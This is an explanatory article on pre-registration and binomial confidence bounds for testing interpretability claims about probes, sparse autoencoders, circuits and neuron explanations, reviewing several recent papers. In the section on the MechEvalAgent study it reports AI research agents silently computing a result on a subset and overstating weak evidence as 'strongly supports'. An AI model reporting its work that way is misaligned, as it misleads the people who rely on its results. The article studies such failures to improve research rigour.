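# Statistical evidence standards for pre-registered tests of interpretability findings

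## What interpretability findings claim and why their evidence is questioned

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a network represents or computes internally. For example, a finding might be that a certain direction in the network's internal state encodes whether a sentence is true, or that a few of its components carry out a certain task. Researchers usually support such a claim with a test on a limited number of examples, and they make many choices about which part of the network to examine and how to score it. Standards of evidence determine when the result of such a test supports the claim. One of the strictest is pre-registration, which became familiar through psychology and in which researchers record the hypothesis, the data they will use, the analysis and the decision rule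 before anyone can know the result.

### Four kinds of finding

The interpretability findings that researchers test are mostly about activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer between its input and output. In a language model, each layer produces one long vector of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activation vector by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a label. Each example outside its training data that it labels correctly counts as one success. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a high score shows the information is present in the activations, but later layers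 may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. If h is the activation vector, an encoder E produces the list z = E(h) and a decoder D turns it back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of z a feature. They hope that one feature will match one concept, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones. A finding might then be that a given feature stands for Python code that reads and writes files. One success is a text on which the feature is on and the concept is present, or on which the feature is off and the concept is absent. What counts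 as "on" depends on a cut-off, and somebody has to pick it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly produces a behaviour. One much-studied circuit has 26 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers test circuits by interfering with them, mostly using two techniques.

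Ablation switches a component off by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average value. If the behaviour gets worse, the network was relying on that component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with values recorded on a different input, usually one the researcher has altered to add or remove the relevant information. The change in the output measures how much the component contributes to the behaviour on the original input.

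Researchers can score a circuit by counting the prompts that the model still completes correctly after they replace all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered input. Barez and colleagues define another measure, behavioural coverage, as the share of prompts on which intervening on the circuit changes the output score by at least a chosen threshold. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. If so, few circuits would pass a test that required all three properties.

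The last kind of finding is a plain-English sentence in which a language model explains a neuron or a feature. Usually, one model reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and proposes what they have in common. A second model uses that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new texts, and the researcher correlates the predictions with the real activations. A binomial test needs a count of successes rather than a correlation, so the second model would have to predict whether the neuron fires on each new text, and each correct prediction would be one success.

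Ninety successes in a hundred for a probe therefore show that something can be read from the activations. The same result for a circuit supports a much stronger claim, that the behaviour survives when the rest of the network receives the wrong information.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of a model's 32 layers, finds that the one at layer 17 is the most accurate, at 91 percent, and reports that figure. Her analysis is exploratory, because she chose the layer after seeing the results. If she then writes down the layer, the trained probe and the scoring rule before collecting new examples, her second analysis is confirmatory, because it follows a plan she fixed before seeing the result. Exploratory analysis is legitimate, and Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would like the field to stay creative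 and chaotic, with plenty of "wild exploratory experiments". The problem arises when a researcher presents an exploratory result as confirmatory.

Psychologists nominally accepted a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) argued that the actual rate was far higher when researchers could decide as they went along how much data to collect, which analysis to run and what to report. Based on computer simulations and two experiments, the paper concluded that in many cases a researcher was more likely to find false evidence for an effect than to correctly find evidence that there was none.

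When there is no effect, a single test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive one time in twenty. If a researcher runs ten independent tests and reports whichever one worked, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Ten versions of the same analysis overlap, so the real figure will usually be lower than that, though still above 5 percent. The risk is the same for a researcher who sincerely believes that the tenth version was the sensible one.

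*False-positive psychology* proposed disclosure as the remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. Disclosure lets readers see a researcher's choices only after she has made them, and it works only if she remembers and reports them all. Pre-registration, which psychologists took up in the following years, addresses the same flexibility earlier by fixing the choices before the data can influence them.

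Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) opened a retrospective on their earlier paper by quoting a 2012 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that had cited it to justify keeping a sample small. The citation had the paper's lesson backwards, because a large sample does not raise the false-positive rate if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

### The same problem in interpretability

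Interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom in their analysis choices. To get a single activation-patching result, a researcher has to choose the layer, component, token position, replacement values and output score. Barez and colleagues say that existing work often reports carefully selected examples or narrow distributions, may leave out failures, and in many cases doesn't adequately compare results with simple baselines such as random activations. This is the judgement of specialists who know the literature, but they don't quantify it.

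Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, do have numbers, though for a rather peculiar sample. They built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that run on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The agents read a project's write-up, rerun its code and mark a checklist of pass-or-fail items. Bai and colleagues put 30 projects through it:

- In ten, an AI research agent had tried to replicate established work, including the John-and-Mary circuit, a network that does modular addition, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
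- In another ten, the research agent had worked on open questions with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm, copes with typos or recognises a question it cannot answer.
- The remaining ten were human-written repositories. They covered the editing of facts in GPT models (a method called ROME), function vectors, universal neurons in GPT-2, belief tracking, concept erasure, the decoding of relations, attention heads that filter lists, vector arithmetic on concepts, hallucination detection and a chess-playing network.

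One checklist item requires key results to include a measure of uncertainty or significance, such as error bars, a confidence interval or a statistical test, and an explanation of what variability it captures. All 20 agent-made projects and 4 of the 10 human-written ones failed this item, or 80 percent overall. The next most common problems in the same group were mismatches between plan and code and poorly justified choices, each affecting 23.3 percent of projects. Negligible effect sizes affected 6.7 percent.

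The scoring rule was harsh because each evaluation ran three times and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. But when Bai and colleagues used the majority result instead, the failure rate for missing statistics stayed at 80 percent, the highest of any item on the checklist.

Some individual cases are more informative than the totals. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent computed its main correlation on only the first 20 examples without disclosing it. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so the selection weakened the agent's claim, but a reader of the write-up could not tell that any selection had taken place. In the John-and-Mary replication, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's baseline performance. In the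 project on unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to published research, because two thirds of the sample came from an AI agent working to the team's own prompts. The human figure is 4 out of 10, with an exact binomial 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 74 percent, and even that interval assumes the ten repositories were drawn at random, which they were not. The marking looks fairly reliable on this point, since human reviewers agreed with the tool on 90 to 100 percent of verdicts for most items of this type. However, those reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, with one reviewer per project, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A finding reported without an error bar may still be true, but readers cannot tell whether it would hold up on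 a second batch of examples.

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong, reproducible if the method keeps identifying the same mechanism across runs and under small perturbations, and predictive if it yields testable expectations about what should happen under specified conditions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, rather than individual projects, against these standards and find that none meets all three.

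| Method family | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The paper's reasons are scattered and uneven in strength. Its case against attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each token, draws on an earlier critique by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos that such pictures help researchers build intuitions without committing them to anything a test could refute. Concept bottleneck models do better because they route every prediction through concepts that experts have labelled. An expert can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes, and in one study of knee X-rays such corrections significantly improved performance. However, the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, and sometimes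 not even to other datasets.

Lee and colleagues spend the most time on sparse autoencoders. Pushing a model along a feature's direction works on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-formatted text, failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. When used for prediction, sparse autoencoders can help uncover mislabelled data but often give null results on inputs unlike their training data.

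The table's ratings are best taken as informed opinion. The probing row has no supporting argument. Circuits are missing from the table, although the text describes hypotheses from causal methods in general as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

The paper's most useful contribution on evidence may be a toy example about a model that translates English into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article. It could be a "doctor" neuron, which would point to a bias, or a "male" neuron, which would be harmless. Both readings would perfectly fit any test set drawn from the same data. Only examples with female doctors or men who are not doctors can distinguish them, and a researcher who has not said beforehand which reading she is testing can claim success either way.

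Other results raise further doubts. In the "dead salmon" studies, standard methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and other work finds circuits that change with the analyst's choices. Researchers who want to answer these doubts first write a pass criterion, the rule that will turn the result into a verdict, and use a binomial confidence bound to account for chance in a small sample. They then set aside a test set that wasn't used to form the claim, and work out what the same test yields when the claimed structure is absent. Next, they settle the remaining analysis choices and lock the whole plan in a form that others can date. They run the test only after these steps, and they accept its verdict.

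## Writing a pass criterion before the test

A pass criterion works only if it leaves the researcher nothing to decide after seeing the result. It must therefore specify the claim, the population of inputs, the unit being counted, the metric, the comparison, the threshold, the sample size, the exclusions and the wording of each verdict.

### A complete criterion for a probe

Consider again the researcher whose layer-17 probe reached 91 percent in an exploratory search, and suppose that the probe labels statements as true or false. Before testing it on new statements, she might write this:

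| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The layer-17 probe, with its weights frozen, tells true statements from false ones on topics absent from its training data. |
| Population | One-sentence English statements about geography, chemistry and sport, from a named list of 5,000 that she has never run through the model. About half contain a negation. |
| Unit | One fact. Each fact supplies one statement, and a coin toss decides whether she uses a true or a false version. |
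| Metric | The share of statements on which the probe's label matches the answer key. A score above zero means "true". |
| Comparison | A classifier with the same training data that sees only the words of each statement and no activations. |
| Threshold | The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on accuracy is above 80 percent. Also, among statements that only one of the two classifiers gets right, the lower bound on the probe's share is above one half. |
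| Sample size | 200 statements, chosen at random and tested once. |
| Exclusions | Two people check the answer key and replace ambiguous statements before she runs the model. She removes nothing afterwards. |
| Verdicts | Invalid test: her code does not reproduce the probe's old scores on 50 training statements. Otherwise, passed: both thresholds met. Failed: 150 or fewer correct, or the probe wins half or fewer of the disagreements. Inconclusive: anything else. |

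With 200 statements, the lower bound on accuracy first exceeds 80 percent at 170 correct. At 150 correct, the matching upper bound is just below 80 percent, so she calls that result a failure. The next section shows how to compute the bounds.

Suppose the probe gets 148 right, or 74 percent. It fails the criterion, but if any one part of the criterion were missing, she could still report success, possibly in good faith.

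Without a written claim, she could say she only meant that layer 17 carries some information about truth, since 74 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without a population, she could split the results by type. If the probe got 91 of the 100 plain statements right and 57 of the 100 with a negation, she could say the finding concerns plain statements, where the probe passes easily. Without a unit, she could run five rewordings of each fact and count the fact as a success if the probe got any of them right.

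The researcher could also switch metrics after the test. A probe can rank statements well but put its cut-off in the wrong place, so she could report how often a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, which might be 86 percent on the same data. If she had not named the word-only classifier as the comparison, she could compare against a probe trained on shuffled labels, which would score about 50 percent. If she had left the threshold open, she could set it at 65 percent and pass, because the lower confidence bound for 148 out of 200 is about 68 percent.

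If she hasn't fixed the sample size in advance, she can check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good. Fourteen correct answers in a row at the start would be enough to pass, since the lower bound for 14 out of 14 is 80.7 percent. If she hasn't fixed the exclusion rules, she can reread the 52 mistakes and decide that some statements were ambiguous. Removing 27 of them would give the probe 148 right out of 173, or 86 percent, and it would pass. She is unlikely to reread the correct answers with the same care.

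Finally, if she had not chosen the wording of the verdicts before the test, she could change no numbers and still write that the evidence "largely supports" the claim.

### Forms of decision rule

The simplest rule passes a finding if the point estimate, meaning the score on the test set, is above the bar. With 200 statements and a bar of 80 percent, that takes 161 correct. The stricter rule in the table requires the lower confidence bound to be above the bar, which takes 170. Their chances of passing a probe depend on its true accuracy:

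| True accuracy | Point estimate above 80 percent | Lower bound above 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 78 percent | 22 percent | 1 percent |
| 80 percent | 47 percent | 4 percent |
| 85 percent | 97 percent | 55 percent |
| 88 percent | over 99 percent | 92 percent |

A probe whose true accuracy is exactly at the bar passes the point-estimate rule almost half the time. A larger sample would not help, because the estimate would still land above the bar about as often as below it. The confidence-bound rule keeps false passes under 5 percent, but it has less power. A probe with a true accuracy of 85 percent, which meets the bar, passes only slightly more than half the time. Testing the probe on more statements would restore that power.

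Neither rule shows that the activations matter. To show that, she needs to require a margin over a baseline. Suppose that, out of 200 statements, both the probe and the word classifier are right on 150, only the probe is right on 27, only the word classifier is right on 13, and neither is right on 10. The probe then scores 88.5 percent and the word classifier 81.5 percent. The word classifier would pass a point-estimate rule at 80 percent even though it doesn't use the network's activations.

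The fair comparison between the probe and the word classifier uses the 40 statements on which they disagree. If the two were equally good, the probe would win 27 or more of those about 2 percent of the time, so the researcher can say that it beats the word classifier. The observed margin is 7 points, but its lower bound is only about 2, so the result would pass a criterion of "better than the baseline" but not "better than the baseline by at least 5 points."

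Her full criterion requires both an accuracy above 80 percent and an advantage over the word classifier. This joint claim is false if any of its conditions is false, and a false condition passes its own test at most 5 percent of the time if each test uses a 95 percent bound. Requiring all conditions to pass therefore keeps false passes at or below 5 percent, however many conditions there are, with no correction for multiple tests. A rule that requires only one condition to pass has the same flaw as reporting whichever of several tests worked. With four independent conditions, all of them false, it gives a false pass 19 percent of the time.

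Requiring every condition to pass again reduces power. If four true conditions each have an 80 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, all four pass 0.8⁴ of the time, or 41 percent. Raising that to 80 percent requires each condition to have about a 95 percent chance of passing. For the probe, suppose the true accuracy is 88 percent and the probe has a 70 percent chance of winning each of 40 disagreements. The accuracy condition then has a power of 92 percent and the comparison about 81 percent. The two tests use the same answers, so they are not independent, but their joint power must lie between 73 and 81 percent.

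Adding a condition that is bound to pass makes a pass criterion longer but no stricter, because it changes neither the test's false-pass rate nor its power.

### Where the threshold comes from

The best basis for a threshold is practical need. If human reviewers will correct the probe's labels and can handle at most 200 mistakes per thousand labels, the probe needs to be right at least 80 percent of the time. Few interpretability findings have a use this definite, so researchers often take a simpler explanation as a baseline and require the finding to do better.

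A pilot study can also suggest a number, but it is easy to misuse. The researcher's 91 percent was the best result from 32 layers, so it probably overstates the probe's performance. Even if it were exactly right, the probe would fail a point-estimate bar of 91 percent about half the time. A pilot is more useful for choosing the sample size.

The remaining source is convention, which makes studies comparable but can stay in use after the reason for it no longer holds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, gives an example involving sparse autoencoders. Researchers check whether two separately trained models have learned the same features by comparing the feature directions in their autoencoders' decoders. McCann counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5, the conventional threshold, and at least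 98 percent matched at the later layers of a small model. But when McCann applied one model's autoencoder to the other model's activations, the reconstruction was worse at every internal site than predicting the average.

Any numerical bar is arbitrary, as critics often point out. Nothing changes inside a network when its probe's accuracy goes from 79 to 80 percent, and another researcher could reasonably have chosen 75 or 85. But if the researcher fixes any of these bars before the test, her chance of a false pass is at most 5 percent. If she chooses after seeing 148 correct answers, she can set the bar at 68 percent and be certain to pass. McCann similarly argues that a claim which misses a bar set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

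A bar of 55 percent, fixed in advance, constrains the researcher as firmly as a higher one, but passing it would mean very little. She still has to justify the number. She should also report the score and its bound next to the verdict, so that a reader who thinks the bar should be 90 percent can apply that instead.

### The four bars in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*

In McCann's own study, the thresholds stayed fixed but other parts of the criterion changed. McCann wanted to test a full specification of how a transformer with about 104,000 parameters works, and set four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The model reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and reports the type of each bracket, how deeply it is nested and whether the sequence is valid so far.

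The behavioural bar uses KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The parametric bar compares weights after searching for the best way to line up the two models. The causal and predictive bars compare the predicted and measured effects of interfering with parts of the model. McCann applied all four bars to the original model, then to four others trained from different random starting points but with the original's input and output weights.

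| Bar | Quantity | Threshold | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Mean KL divergence between specified and actual outputs | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed; one scored 0.00019 |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in weights | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Causal | Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.524 to 0.694, all failed |
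| Predictive | Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.524 to 0.694, all failed |

Three of the four criteria were met on the original model, but McCann warns readers not to take this as a good result, because it was impossible to fail those three.

The original plan was to compile the specification from a hand-written program, but the compiler was not available. McCann also came to think that such a specification would describe its author's beliefs rather than the model. The specification used instead was the trained model itself, slightly simplified and with each part labeled by its role. The weight comparison therefore compared the model with itself, and the difference was zero.

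The causal and predictive bars also stopped being meaningful tests, because McCann changed the prediction method while keeping the correlation threshold of 0.99. The planned method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing a component from the slope of the output at the component's current value. Across five models, its predictions had correlations of between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope along the whole path from the component's average value to its current one. By a mathematical identity, that sum equals the effect of replacing the component with its average, apart from small numerical errors, so the correlation was bound to be close to 1. It rose above 0.9995 on every model.

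McCann discloses all this clearly, but the paper lists only one deviation from the original plan, a different way of penalising large weights in training. The new specification and the new prediction method are also deviations, and they affected the verdicts more.

That leaves the behavioural bar, which the original model missed by a factor of 1.74. McCann describes the measurement as comparing the model's outputs with the correct answers, so it mostly tests how well the model does the task and provides little evidence about what happens inside the model.

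The rule also used a point estimate with no confidence bound. In a separate check on 100,000 samples, the same model scored 0.000232, a third higher than in the main test. Both values are above the threshold, but a model closer to the threshold could have passed or failed depending on the sample.

The plan seems to have had no fixed wording for results like these. McCann calls the original model's score a near-miss and uses the same term for another model that missed by a factor of 1.90, but elsewhere describes a model that missed by a factor of 1.67 as having "failed". All three failed the criterion, which required a score below 0.0001.

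The other models were a real test of the remaining bars because their weights and component effects could differ from the original's. They failed by wide margins, and no model met all four bars. McCann points out that the causal and predictive columns are identical because both used the same measurement on the same ten components, so the four bars were effectively three.

One check showed that the pass thresholds can rule out a wrong model. McCann built a decoy by averaging neighbouring rows of the weights that output nesting depth. Its behavioural score was 977 times worse than the real model's, and its parametric score was 0.357 instead of zero.

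The paper's main finding is that separately trained models use internal coordinates that differ by a random rotation. This finding came from investigating the failures, and none of the four pre-registered bars measures the rotation. The abstract nevertheless presents the finding as validated through those bars, although their role was to expose the problem that the rotation was meant to explain.

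### What counts as one job

A dispute in October 2026 was about how to define what researchers were counting. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He ran preliminary audits of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, "often with small related offshoots", about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

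Cammarata doesn't state alongside these figures how many poles the audits covered or what rule assigned the labels, though he may well have fixed a rule beforehand. The number of poles affects how precise the figures are. A result of 90 out of 100 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 82 to 95 percent, while 450 out of 500 would have an interval of about 87 to 92 percent.

The classification rule matters more, because Cammarata says the share changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what one counts as "one thing". The three groups also add up to about 100 percent, which leaves no group for poles with two unrelated functions. Such a pole would count against his thesis, but in this scheme it could only appear as "not yet understood".

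According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He said that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees one job with offshoots, but a stricter reader could see both a spelling detector and a home-improvement detector in the neuron.

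The 90 percent figure includes poles with offshoots, so the objection applies directly to it. If a strict reader rejected a third of the poles counted in that figure, it would drop to 60 percent, and if she rejected half, it would drop to 45. Auditing more poles would not resolve the disagreement, because she and Cammarata could agree on everything a neuron responds to and still label it differently. In a later passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata recommends counting a neuron with two or three meanings as a single neuron whose meanings belong together, and very few neurons could count as polysemantic under that rule.

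Raters may also see one job where there isn't one, because a rater who is free to keep looking will find something in common between almost any two sets of examples. For years, the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings was an image neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at it again and saw within seconds that both are V-shaped. He may be right that the neuron has one job, and he reports that it also responds to other pointed shapes.

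A criterion could control for this. One rater would see half of the texts that strongly activate a pole and write a single description, with no "or" in it. Another would use the description to pick out the remaining texts from close alternatives. The raters would also receive some piles that secretly mix texts from two unrelated neurons. If they often found one job in those as well, the 90 percent would reflect the raters' tendency to find a single job more than it reflected the network.

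Cammarata does not consider the number very important. He says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks it matters more to ask why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for exploratory work, but other people quoted the percentage as a finding. Some compared it with the 1.7 percent of neurons that his 2023 project at OpenAI had managed to interpret, though thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that in GPT-2 XL, the older model the 2023 project studied, about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

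Later studies count other things, so they have not checked the 90 percent figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to the other components it works with, and found that most neurons have a single mode or one dominant mode. They accept that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, which is close to Nanda's point. They also report that a written description predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron will fire, when the alternative is random text. A description of the form "diy, or do it yourself" could do just as well on that test, so the result does not show how many jobs a neuron has.

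*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Because this figure counts cases rather than neurons, it would not include a neuron that served two unrelated concepts on different occasions. One example neuron adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judging this neuron by what activates it would give it two unrelated jobs, even though it does the same thing in both settings.

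The choice of metric can reverse the answer. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised prediction error by 2.9 percent, and the post used that result as its limit for 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed grew about twentyfold. Unless researchers name the metric beforehand, they can cite the share to support a prediction that larger models are cleaner, or the number to support the opposite prediction.

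## Binomial confidence bounds on small test sets

The probe's pass criterion required at least 170 correct labels out of 200 before the researcher could claim accuracy above 80 percent. This threshold comes from a binomial confidence bound, a limit on the true success rate computed from k successes in n trials. The calculation assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success, so five rewordings of one fact do not count as five trials.

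### Deriving the Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose the probe labels 18 of 20 statements correctly. Its true accuracy, p, is the share it would get right across the whole population of statements. For any assumed value of p, the chance of k or more successes in n trials is

P(X ≥ k | p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials succeed. If p were 0.70, the probe would get 18 or more right 3.5 percent of the time. If p were 0.75, it would do so 9.1 percent of the time. The chance keeps rising with p, and it reaches 5 percent at p = 0.717. At any lower accuracy, a score this good would turn up less than one time in twenty, so the researcher rules those accuracies out. The value 0.717 is the one-sided 95 percent Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which takes its name from the two statisticians who published the method in 1934.

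In general, for an error level α, the lower bound L and the upper bound U are the solutions of

P(X ≥ k | L) = α and P(X ≤ k | U) = α

Nobody has to solve these by trial and error. Imagine drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and calling each one below p a success. There are at least k successes exactly when the k-th smallest number is below p, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The bounds are therefore quantiles of beta distributions:

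L = B⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1) and U = B⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

Here B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. When k = 0 the lower bound is 0, and when k = n the upper bound is 1. In Python, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.05, 18, 3)` returns 0.717.

A probe passes if its lower bound is above 0.80, which happens only when a probe with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80 would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting k or more statements right. With 200 statements, such a probe gets 169 or more right about 6 percent of the time and 170 or more about 4 percent of the time, so the smallest passing score is 170. A probe with a lower true accuracy reaches 170 even less often. The false-pass rate is therefore at most 5 percent at any sample size.

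A two-sided 95 percent interval uses α = 0.025 for each bound. For 18 correct out of 20, it runs from 0.683 to 0.988. One-sided and two-sided bounds are easy to confuse. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), which examines unsupported claims by two language models that can use tools, prints lower and upper bounds together in brackets but states that each is a separate one-sided 95 percent bound, so the pair forms a 90 percent interval. A registered plan must state which bound it uses, because 14 correct out of 14 meets a threshold of 0.80 with the one-sided bound but not with the two-sided bound, where a perfect score needs at least 17 items to pass.

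### Four intervals for the same score

Most textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval. With p̂ = k/n for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula treats the observed rate as if it followed a normal distribution, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the observed rate itself. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it asks which true rates p are compatible with the data when the spread is the one that p would produce. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

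(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It comes from using the data to update a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, so after k successes in n trials, the interval runs from the 2.5 to the 97.5 percent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. By convention, its upper end is 1 when every trial succeeds.

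| Two-sided 95 percent interval | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.769 to 1.031 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.839 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 0.716 to 0.979 | 0.883 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.683 to 0.988 | 0.832 to 1 |

The Wald interval for a score of 18 out of 20 includes impossible accuracies above 100 percent. For 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies that the probe never makes a mistake.

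A more general way to judge an interval is by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. A 95 percent interval should have 95 percent coverage. For a probe with a true accuracy of 0.95 tested on 20 statements, the Wald interval has 64 percent coverage. The probe scores 20 out of 20 in 36 percent of tests, and the interval is then the single point 1, which excludes 0.95. The interval also excludes 0.95 when the score is very low, but such scores are rare.

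*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the problem persists with larger samples and with rates near one half. At n = 100, the Wald interval covers 95.2 percent of the time if the true rate is 0.106 and 91.1 percent if it is 0.107. For a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 95.3 percent with 17 trials and 91.9 percent with 40. In their most extreme example, the true rate is 0.005, and coverage rises to 94.5 percent at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. These jumps occur because k must be a whole number. At 592 trials, the upper limit of the interval for a single success falls just below 0.005, so the interval misses the true rate in every sample with exactly one success, which is about 15 percent of samples. Brown and colleagues also checked the rules of thumb in 11 popular textbooks, such as using the Wald interval only when np and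 n(1 − p) are at least 5, and found that they do not prevent these failures.

The same formula is common in language-model evaluation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that the formula suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but not the small specialised ones that are becoming more common. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, underlies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of answers for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, 95 percent Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed answers, also contained it less than 95 percent of the time. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some models'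 Wald intervals extended above 1 and others had zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible beforehand. Their simulation favors the Bayesian interval because it drew the accuracies from the same uniform distribution, which guarantees that the interval has the right average coverage. They also repeated the simulation with mismatched priors and report that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the Wald intervals. The case against the Wald interval doesn't depend on whether the prior matches the simulated accuracies.

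Both papers advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval for everyday use because it is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. But they make an exception for anyone who needs coverage never to drop below the stated level. A pass criterion needs that guarantee because it has to hold at one particular true rate, the bar, and the coverage of Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is right only on average over many possible true rates.

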